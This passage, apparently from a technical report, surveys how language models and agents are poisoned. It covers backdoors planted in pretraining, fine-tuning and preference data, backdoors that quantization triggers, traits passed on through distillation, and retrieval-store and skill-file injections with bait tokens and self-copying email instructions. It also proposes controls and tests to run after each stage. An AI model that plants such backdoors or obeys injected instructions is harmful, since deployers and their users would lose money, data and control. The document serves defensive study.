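- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms whose pages load their text by script and so reach the archive empty. Press releases on the same network, which load normally, did turn up in the model.

A page in the archive may therefore never be used for training. DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, but its tests don't support a claim that strong.

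Better evidence that propaganda can influence models through training comes from research on ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) documented Chinese state media in open training sets, then ran pretraining experiments and tested commercial models, which gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* adds that similar patterns appeared across 37 countries. The researchers describe this comparison between countries as correlational, which is why they studied China in more depth. A government that controls its country's press does not need to target crawlers, because they collect its newspapers anyway.

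### Separating training from live search

A website can influence a chatbot's answers through the model's training data or through web searches the chatbot runs while answering. Much of the alarm about the Pravda network is based on tests that do not separate the two. The distinction affects the fix, because blocking a site stops its influence through search but does not change the model's weights.

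The published rates vary widely. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. An audit the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported disinformation and 8% cited the network. The audit criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

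In July 2026, InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* reported a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives figures of 70% and 71% for two models, based on 128 answers each. In December 2026, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* reported that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested.

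The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. GDI chose topics that mainstream media hardly cover, so a search could find little besides the network's stories. In the April 2025 audit, almost all of the 34 answers that cited the network were responses to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. Greene and Shapiro found even less propaganda in answers to general questions about Ukraine than in answers about the Kremlin's own narratives. A person who asks about the war in ordinary terms runs a low risk, much lower than someone who looks up an obscure rumour.

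This pattern is consistent with live search, but the model could also have learned an obscure claim in training from the only pages that made it. An auditor can distinguish the two by asking each question twice, once with search on and once with it off. The auditor can also check dates, because a model cannot have learned a false story in training if the story first appeared after its training data ended.

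### From one release to the next

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of users changing a system through the records it keeps. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because exchanges with hostile users had led it to post offensive tweets, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025).

The loop from use back to training is usually slower now, and its effects appear in a later release. Cesarano and Monperrus list what a deployed system can record for reuse: requests, answers, retrieved passages, tool calls, ratings, and indirect signs of satisfaction, such as how much a user edited the answer. Different people control different parts of this data. For example, only a user can give a rating, but a supplier can write an email that ends up in the same log.

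Suppose the wholesaler's assistant ignores the supplier register and prepares a payment using new bank details from a false email. The clerk approves the payment because the supplier is familiar and the amount is plausible. The contractor's selection program keeps approved sessions, so this one goes into the next fine-tuning set as an example of good work. The training program treats the clerk's approval as covering the whole session, including the decision to ignore the register.

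Batzolis and colleagues describe hostile feedback that returns to training in this way, but they derive the risk by analysis rather than measuring it. It is still unclear how often this happens in commercial systems.

Private information can also reach a model's users this way. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 the names of certain companies, the model supplied their phone numbers and web addresses, which it had apparently learned from archived press releases. Those details were public, but if a provider trains on conversations, its next model could give a customer a bank account number that a clerk had pasted into one of them. This is more likely if the number appears in many conversations, as a regular supplier's would.

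### What each control costs and misses

A collector can keep fixed copies of its data and check their hashes before each training run. When the dataset is a list of web addresses, hash checks can discard a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues revisited a 2018 list of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, most of them presumably harmless, since websites often resize and recompress images. A collector can avoid this loss by storing complete copies if it has the space and the legal right.

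Hashes are also easy to get wrong. One version of the LAION-5B dataset had hashes of each address and caption, which left the images unprotected. For two older face datasets, most of the popular download scripts ignored the hashes.

Excluding listed sources is the easiest protection against a known campaign. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. An exclusion list misses sites that nobody has reported yet, as well as material that arrives through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia citing the network's domains as sources, and any website can forward crawlers to Poison Fountain so that the text appears under the website's own address. An allowlist, which admits only approved sources, keeps out unknown sites but also excludes most of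 the web, and the loss is worst for languages with few large publishers. Outsiders can also still add text through the comment sections of approved sites.

Every serious pipeline already filters out a lot of junk, but using the same filters to catch deliberate errors would also remove good data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FineWeb's filters kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text and only 0.3% of real technical documentation, so a stricter setting would remove the real documentation first. Language models were also poor judges. Six of them agreed with human reviewers at between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Running the code and checking the facts would work better but is too expensive for billions of pages. Graf and colleagues propose the cheaper step of removing comments before filtering, though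 this would also remove useful discussions.

Waiting before adding new content to the training data helps when someone is checking that content and removing what is malicious. On English Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors revert in time from 50% to 90%. The data would be a day older, which hardly matters for pretraining. But waiting even a month doesn't help with a comment on an abandoned blog, where nobody is moderating, and editors may never notice a false statement that looks reasonable.

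Records of use need to be stored separately, with their own rule for which ones enter the training data. The safest rule excludes every session in which the model read outside text, but that would exclude nearly all of the accounts assistant's sessions, because its job is to read supplier mail. The contractor could instead admit only sessions in which the payment matched the supplier register, limit how many come from any one supplier, and replace account numbers with invented ones. This takes staff time and still misses a false instruction that has not yet affected a payment. The contractor can also have someone read every example in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand, which a pretraining team cannot do with its data.

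### What the collector should be able to show

A good test of the collector's records is whether they show which training runs used text from a given domain. This requires the address, capture time and hash of every document, and the version of the filters that let it through. For labels, the collector needs the annotators' instructions and a record of which group did the labeling. For usage records, it needs the release that produced the session, the account, and any outside documents in the model's context.

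A page's address and crawl time matter because a search for its text can fail. Poison Fountain writes a new response to every request, so there is no fixed passage to search for. Zhang and colleagues traced the tarpit page in FineWeb by matching its timestamp, to the second, with a visit in Common Crawl's records.

The records also have to show which models were trained on each document. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Developers had already used that dataset to build many image generators, and nobody could list them all.

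Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker who can edit records of the data's history can make poisoned data look clean, so the people who add data should not be able to change those records. Very detailed records can also reveal how the collector's systems work, so an outside assessor may need to see the full records on the collector's premises instead of receiving a copy.

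## Testing what survives training, fine-tuning and copying

Poisoned text that gets past the collector works only if it changes the model and the change survives what developers do next. Developers follow pretraining with *post-training*, further rounds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Other people then copy the model, compress it, fine-tune it again or train new models on its output. What the attacker plants strongly affects how much poisoned text is needed and whether the later steps remove its effect. The experiments so far seem to conflict because their designs differ.

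### A near-constant number of documents

The figure of 250 poisoned documents, used above to estimate the risk from comment sections, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

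Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

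The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of triggered questions once the dataset included somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether it held 1,000 examples in total or 100,000.

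These results concern planting a backdoor, and an appendix to the paper tests whether it lasts. The researchers took two GPT-3.5 models they had poisoned with 90 and 180 examples, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Training on at least 100 of these new examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. The same kind of training brought it almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that they had poisoned during pretraining.

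This was an easy test for the defender because the new examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot write such examples on purpose. Normal safety training will sometimes include them anyway, because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests and some backdoors make models comply with those requests. But it is unlikely to include examples that counter a planted bank account number.

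Training on unrelated clean data also weakened backdoors, but more slowly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

### Small doses at two stages

Post-training usually has at least two stages, and different people may supply the data for each. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for two such stages, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

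The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. The researchers poisoned some of these refusals by adding an ordinary-sounding sentence to the request as a trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of them (2%) was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It still refused nearly all harmful requests without it.

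The second stage trained the model on pairs of answers, with one of each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model directly on these pairs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a separate reward model, which learns from the pairs how to score answers. When the pairs were clean, both methods reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

The researchers then poisoned the pairs too, by swapping the better and worse answers wherever the trigger appeared. With DPO, the smallest model gave these results:

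| Poisoned refusals, first stage | Poisoned pairs, DPO stage | Success on triggered harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180 examples) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22 examples) | 1% | 100% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the pattern a "single-attacker illusion" because each attack looks negligible when tested alone. This is only partly true for DPO, where an attacker with 1.5% of the pairs needed almost no help from a second attacker. The paper also treats 0.5% plus 1% as the same budget as 1.5%, although the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes.

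The description fits PPO much better. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of poisoned refusals followed by clean PPO. Combining the two kinds of poisoning produced a strong backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest.

Both stages used the same trigger in these tests. When the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, the later trigger dominated under DPO, and neither had much effect under PPO. Two attackers working independently to poison different datasets would therefore help each other little. The danger comes from one attacker with access to both datasets, perhaps through a labelling company that supplies them.

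In one experiment, Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, and the later poison could not revive the backdoor. The clean stage worked as a defence, at least in that model. This is evidence against their own conclusion that clean preference training switches a backdoor off without removing it.

### From pretraining to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked poisoned data through a whole pipeline. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of that text, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 short documents.

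All training after pretraining was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on roughly 140,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could grade. This produced an agent whose output runs as commands on the user's computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would let the attacker run any program on that computer.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary type of file path that some users would include in their own requests, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after planting the poison.

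The agent received each test request 32 times. The table shows how often a single try succeeded and how many requests succeeded at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, single try | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 | Rare trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
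| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, and results varied widely. The middle model averaged 51.9%, but its runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model averaged 50.9% on a single try, with runs from 37.2% to 61.8%.

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure is better for estimating what happens to one user on one occasion. Neither can be worked out from the other, because some requests are far more vulnerable than others. In one run of the largest model with the rare trigger, a single try succeeded 3.96% of the time. If every request had carried that same risk, the share with at least one success in 32 tries would have been:

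1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 0.73, or 73%

The actual share was 20.0%. Most of the successes came from a minority of requests, so a tester should try many different requests before repeating any.

The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. The results in the table come from documents that stated the planted rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a technical note. Hu and colleagues also tried sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. In the largest model, these worked at least once in 32 tries only 3.2% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The researchers suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned way of responding but does not correct a learned falsehood, which is plausible, though they did not test it directly. The more effective form is also harder to filter out, because prose is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

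Normal testing would not have revealed the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The finished agents never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on the study's own test requests without the trigger.

A test with the right trigger could also have missed the backdoor if it was run too early. After pretraining, the largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 tries for only 0.4% of requests with the rare trigger. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so for 13.1%. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it had little chance to act on the backdoor. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the figure only slightly.

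### Why the counts disagree

The next table converts the percentages to counts to make these experiments easier to compare. Hu and colleagues' results are for the 4-billion-parameter model after all post-training, with one training run per row. They give the share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training tokens | Result |
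|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable gibberish, before any post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

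Poisoning 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens takes 500,000 tokens, about as many as Souly and colleagues used. That amount reliably produced gibberish in their experiment, but in the agent experiment it produced a working attack on 1.4% of requests. Gibberish is easy to learn because any random tokens will do, whereas the agent had to reproduce one command exactly. The agent's backdoor also had to survive three stages of clean training that the gibberish backdoor didn't go through.

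Hu and colleagues' attack failed in all five runs that used 250 documents, across three model sizes. But their documents were only about an eighth as long as Souly and colleagues' documents, so the two counts of 250 represent different amounts of text.

The results at the lowest doses are fragile. Of the 1,000 test requests, 1.4% is 14 and 0.8% is 8, a difference too small to show that less poison works better. With 500,000 tokens of poison, a single try succeeded 0.07% of the time. This run shows that a trace of the backdoor can get through the whole pipeline at that dose.

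The number of poisoned documents needed may not stay nearly constant for every kind of attack. In another set of single runs by Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the larger model trained on 100 billion. Chance could explain some of that gap, as could dilution by the larger training set. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of dilution in *Phantom Transfer*, where they planted a hidden preference during fine-tuning. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

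The effect of poisoned data also depends on when it appears in training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments during a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. One experiment planted a backdoor that made the model reveal its prompt. Others showed that data seen late in training has more influence on the finished model, and that models forget much of what they see rarely. Repeating benchmark questions and their answers four times in the training data raised the model's score on them by about one percentage point, while 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase of specially selected data, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poisoned data affects a model in that phase.

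This research does not settle how vulnerable the largest commercial models are. Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no harder to poison even as their training data grew. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when the amount of training data stayed the same. Both results suggest that size does not protect a model, but Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues only up to 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect production-scale models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three sizes, the largest of which is less than seven times the smallest. Commercial post-training is also much longer than theirs and might remove more of the poisoning's effect. Their work also hasn't shown that an attacker can plant something more flexible than a fixed command, such as a habit of adding subtle flaws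 suited to whatever code the model is editing.

### Fine-tuned and merged copies

A company that downloads a model usually gets one developer's modified version of another's model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Developers had used 136 of them as the base for 419 fine-tuned models, which people had downloaded 22,963 times. The database had also flagged 43 of the 419.

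The true spread is probably wider, because the family tree depends on labels in each model's description and scanners had not checked every descendant. One flagged text classifier had 24 descendants, most of them unscanned. Flagged models also appeared in 5,040 public code repositories. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in how that code loaded the models and found no check on where the model came from in any of those patterns.

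The flags cover unsafe files and altered model structures, but not poisoned training data. Some older file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Converting the weights to a format that stores only numbers removes that danger, and four of the classifier's 24 descendants had been converted. But the conversion copies every weight exactly, so it preserves any backdoor learned from poisoned data. A clean result from a file scanner is therefore not evidence that a model is free of such backdoors.

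Whether a learned backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on the same factors that divided the three poisoning studies. Clean preference training removed nearly all of the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during fine-tuning, but the one Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived three clean stages. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model behaved well until a customer's fine-tuning activated the planted behaviour. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A good test result for a model therefore does not show that models derived from it are safe.

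Developers also make new models by merging, or combining the weights of two or more existing models, often by averaging them. Merging might dilute a planted behaviour or preserve it, and none of the three poisoning studies tested which. The paper on hijacking shows that a disguised add-on adapter can take over a trustworthy model, so a deployer could verify the main model's signature and still run a compromised system. In both cases, testers need the finished combination because tests on its parts do not cover it.

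### Compression as a trigger

Quantization makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by rounding its weights to a limited set of values. In the simplest version, a scale *s* sets the spacing between permitted values, and each weight *w* becomes:

ŵ = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

Compressing models by rounding their weights can turn a huge number of different full-precision models into the same model. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The original models may behave differently from one another, so an attacker can publish one that behaves well but rounds to a model that does not. The published model passes every test at full precision, and the deployer activates the attack by compressing it.

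Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built models with backdoors that compression triggers, for translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. In tests at full precision, the models never confused friendly and hostile forces. After compression, they swapped the two in up to 85.02% of relevant messages. The messages were artificial and followed templates, which may have made the corruption easier to learn, so this rate may not apply to real traffic. The attack's success also varied with the rounding method and the type of model, but the number of bits per weight did not predict it. An outside attacker has to guess which method a deployer will choose, while someone inside the supply chain may know.

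*AGENTQ* (2026) reports a case in which a tool-using agent was asked to calculate the return on an investment. At full precision, the agent called the correct tool in all 10 runs. After compression, it still did so, but in every run it also called a second tool that it had no reason to use for this request. The user would have received a correct answer from either version. Adding a trigger phrase to the request made no difference, because compression alone had activated the behaviour.

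The paper also identifies a flaw in the usual way of testing such agents. Some test sets offer the agent only the tools relevant to each task, so it cannot call the unwanted one. A company's real system typically offers its full list of tools every time.

*ReQOR* (2026) lists other behaviours an attacker could plant: text of the attacker's choosing, needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. Most compression involves no attacker. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites a study in which rounding to 4 bits largely preserved trustworthy behaviour, but adds that good scores on ordinary tasks can hide the remaining risks.

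### Traits that pass through generated data

In distillation, developers train a student model on text written by a teacher model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that the student can pick up traits the text never mentions. They gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too, although a reviewer who read every example would have seen only numbers. The version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed references to the trait.

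Several conditions limit this effect. A press summary from Nature Asia notes that the traits in the study were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, and that the mechanism was unclear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different original models. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of generated examples. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect only in low-rank training, the lower-compute method that produces adapters, and not when all the weights could change.

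The effect also extends beyond number sequences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates it on seven new tasks and offers a method for identifying an inherited trait that nobody had thought to look for.

The wholesaler's accounts assistant meets the main condition, that the teacher and student have the same base model, because its contractor trains each new version on sessions that the current version wrote. A few thousand sessions are probably too few to produce the effect, but the risk would grow if the contractor combined the logs of many customers.

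Choosing a teacher from another model family may not stop a hidden preference from reaching the student. Draganov and colleagues found that one passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through ordinary questions with short answers. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped it, including one in which another model rewrote every answer. The strength of the effect varied widely, and for one target, the share of test answers that named it ranged from 6% to 96% across three student models.

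These experiments favored the attacker, since in most of them every training example came from the biased teacher. The planted trait was a liking for a person, country or religion, which is very different from making an agent run a command. However, the team did tie the preference to a trigger. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, whether traits persist when students become teachers in turn is still an open question.

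### What to test after each stage

Each time someone changes the weights, the new model needs its own test. The useful comparison is usually with the version just before the change, on the same requests.

| After this stage | What to test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Suspected triggers, on a copy that has had a short trial fine-tuning in the final format | Behaviour that appears only after full agent training |
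| Supervised fine-tuning | Harmful and high-risk requests, with and without suspected triggers | Poison in the next stage that strengthens a weak backdoor |
| Preference training | The same requests, plus the tasks the deployed system will perform | Triggers that nobody has guessed |
| Merging or adding an adapter | The finished combination | Any other combination of the same parts |
| Quantization | The compressed file, with the full list of tools, against the full-precision copy | Other rounding methods |
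| Distillation | The student, against a control student | Traits that nobody thought to ask about |

A control student shows which traits came from the teacher and which from the training process. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes training this second student in exactly the same way as the first, but on text from a version of the teacher without the trait. This doubles the compute needed for student training, which is manageable for a small model.

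A pass is stronger evidence when the test has been run more times. The full-precision agent in *AGENTQ* made no unwanted calls in 10 runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, since an agent with that rate would still pass 10 runs about one time in 20. In Hu and colleagues' run with 500,000 poisoned tokens, the unwanted behaviour occurred in 0.07% of tries. A tester would need about 4,300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare, and would also need the right trigger. Without the trigger, no number of tries would be enough, and the developer would have to scan the weights or limit what the agent can do.

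A developer can run good tests on each stage separately, pass them all, and still release a compromised model. Suppose the wholesaler's contractor buys refusal examples and preference pairs from the same labelling company, where an intruder has poisoned both. The contractor tests the refusal examples with clean preference pairs, and the backdoor disappears. It then tests the preference pairs on a cleanly fine-tuned model and again finds almost nothing. Both datasets pass, but a PPO run that uses them together could produce the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues found. To catch it, the contractor has to run the real datasets through the whole training sequence and test the resulting model.

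The contractor can also measure what its own pipeline removes. It can train a copy of the model that it will never release to add a made-up word after a made-up order code, then count how often the word appears after each later stage. Hu and colleagues' results suggest planting the rule both as sample conversations and as plain statements, because a rule planted only through conversations fades much faster and would make the pipeline look more thorough than it is. If the word survives, clean data in the later stages will not be enough to protect the contractor. If it disappears, the test shows only that the pipeline removed this behaviour at this amount of planted data.

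The last test should use exactly what the deployer will run, including the compressed weights, the adapter and the list of tools. If the hosting company later moves from 8-bit to 4-bit weights, someone has to run that test again, even though nobody has retrained the model.

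## Deciding what may enter the model's context

The wholesaler's release test could not cover text that people add to its data stores later, such as changes to the policy folder, which 40 people can edit. The wholesaler therefore has to decide in advance which sources may reach the model and what each may cause the model to do.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay this week's invoice from a supplier called Brandt. The software assembles the context roughly like this:

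1. It loads the system instructions, which the contractor wrote and the wholesaler approved, along with the tool descriptions and any saved notes.
2. It adds instruction files for the project. Some load in full every time. A *skill*, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task, starts with only its name and a short description, and the model opens the rest if the task seems to need it.
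3. It adds the clerk's request.
4. It searches the policy index for text related to the request and adds the five best matches.
5. The model asks for Brandt's emails. The software fetches them, appends them to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.
6. The model asks for Brandt's entry in the supplier register, and the software appends that too, including the remarks Brandt typed. The model then requests the payment.

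By this point the context contains text from the contractor, the clerk, several policy editors and Brandt. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) rank such text by privilege, with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's request below them and third-party content at the bottom. They point out that nothing in current models enforces this ranking. An operating system can stop a visitor's program from overwriting a protected file because the processor checks each attempt. No comparable check applies to a language model's input, and the markers that label a passage as system instructions or outside text are only more tokens.

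### How one document keeps coming back

Suppose someone with an editor's password saves a file in the policy folder saying that invoices from existing suppliers need no register check. Overnight, the software splits the file into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, such that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software stores these in the index. When a clerk asks a question, it embeds the question as well and scores every passage *d* against the question *q*:

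score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it is highest when they point the same way. If the software takes five passages, the planted one only has to outscore the fifth-best genuine passage. It can do so whenever anyone asks a similar question, until someone removes it from the index.

For an attacker, getting a search system to retrieve a malicious passage is harder than writing one. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted ordinary attack text in 11 document collections, and the search never returned it for natural questions. They then added bait words to the front of the text, using the embedding model to repeatedly score how well different strings matched the target question. With five to ten tokens of bait, the search returned the planted text almost every time in seven of the collections.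 The bait cost as little as $0.21 per target question.

The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but the number of genuine passages that matched the question well did. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine passage scored 0.82 on average when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that attacks worked less often when the store held more correct text on the question. The wholesaler is therefore most vulnerable on questions its policies barely cover.

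Splitting documents into passages can defeat an attack by separating the text written to get retrieved from the malicious instruction. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks worked only when documents were not split, for example because they were short. Splitting therefore offers little protection, since an attacker can write a short document.

Planted text can also spread to new documents. Chang and colleagues gave an email agent a message telling it to include the same instructions in the mail it sent. In the most effective version of the attack, an agent using GPT-4o-mini copied the instructions in 64% of runs, and one using GPT-4o in 18%. Each copy arrives in another mailbox as mail from a colleague, and deleting the original message does not remove the copies.

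### How often poisoned stores work

The best-known early experiment is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which planted five texts for each question in a very large store. Later work mostly plants one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) wrote each planted document as a news update that used invented events and authorities to explain why the old answer no longer held. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) planted rules in a small store of policies, which is closer to the wholesaler's case.

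| Experiment | Size of store | Planted items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages | Five per question | Attacker's answer in 91% to 100% of cases |
| Chang and colleagues, question answering | 26,000 to 8.8 million documents | One per question | Attacker's answer often close to 100% of the time |
| Chang and colleagues, team of agents | One Enron employee's email | One email per question | Theft of login keys in up to 80% of runs |
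| Lu and colleagues | 115 to 9,139 passages | One per question | Attacker's answer in 61% to 91% of cases |
| *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* | About 60 rules | One rule | Retrieved for about 85% of prompts |

The last row counts only retrieval, so the share of prompts on which the model followed the planted rule could be much lower. The results of Lu and colleagues should be discounted for a different reason. They planted documents for 100 questions in one shared store. The smallest version of that store held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so nearly half of its contents were planted. The attack succeeded least often, at 61% to 63%, in the version with 9,139 genuine passages.

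Chang and colleagues used realistic stores, but their attacker knew the question and could query the embedding model. Bait made for one embedding model sometimes failed against another. For example, bait built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. The researchers did not test systems that combine vector search with keyword search or re-rank results with a second model, though many commercial systems do one or both.

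Whether the attack stole login keys depended heavily on how the agents divided the work. When a single GPT-4o agent both read the email and ran the code, the attack succeeded in at most 4% of runs. In the team, one agent read the email and another ran code for it. The researchers suggest that the second agent trusted its teammate and never saw the suspicious email.

One planted passage is usually enough for an attack to succeed once the search returns it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 92 successful attacks that had used several passages and found that a single passage would have produced the same answer in 91 of them. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models from four vendors and found that the most effective wording varied by model. A deployer therefore learns little from seeing one published attack fail on its own system.

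### Files that are supposed to give instructions

A policy document can be labelled as reference material, but instruction files and skills exist to tell the model what to do, so a defence that teaches the model to ignore instructions in outside text would make them useless. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation skill with an extra line telling the agent to back up each edited file to a server. The same line would be a sensible backup instruction if the company owns the server and theft if it doesn't.

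One study paired lines planted in 23 skills with ordinary tasks, in 202 combinations, and measured attack success rates of up to 80%. It also tested some openly harmful instructions five times each, changing the skill, the line's position and the task. For most models, more than half of these instructions worked at least once.

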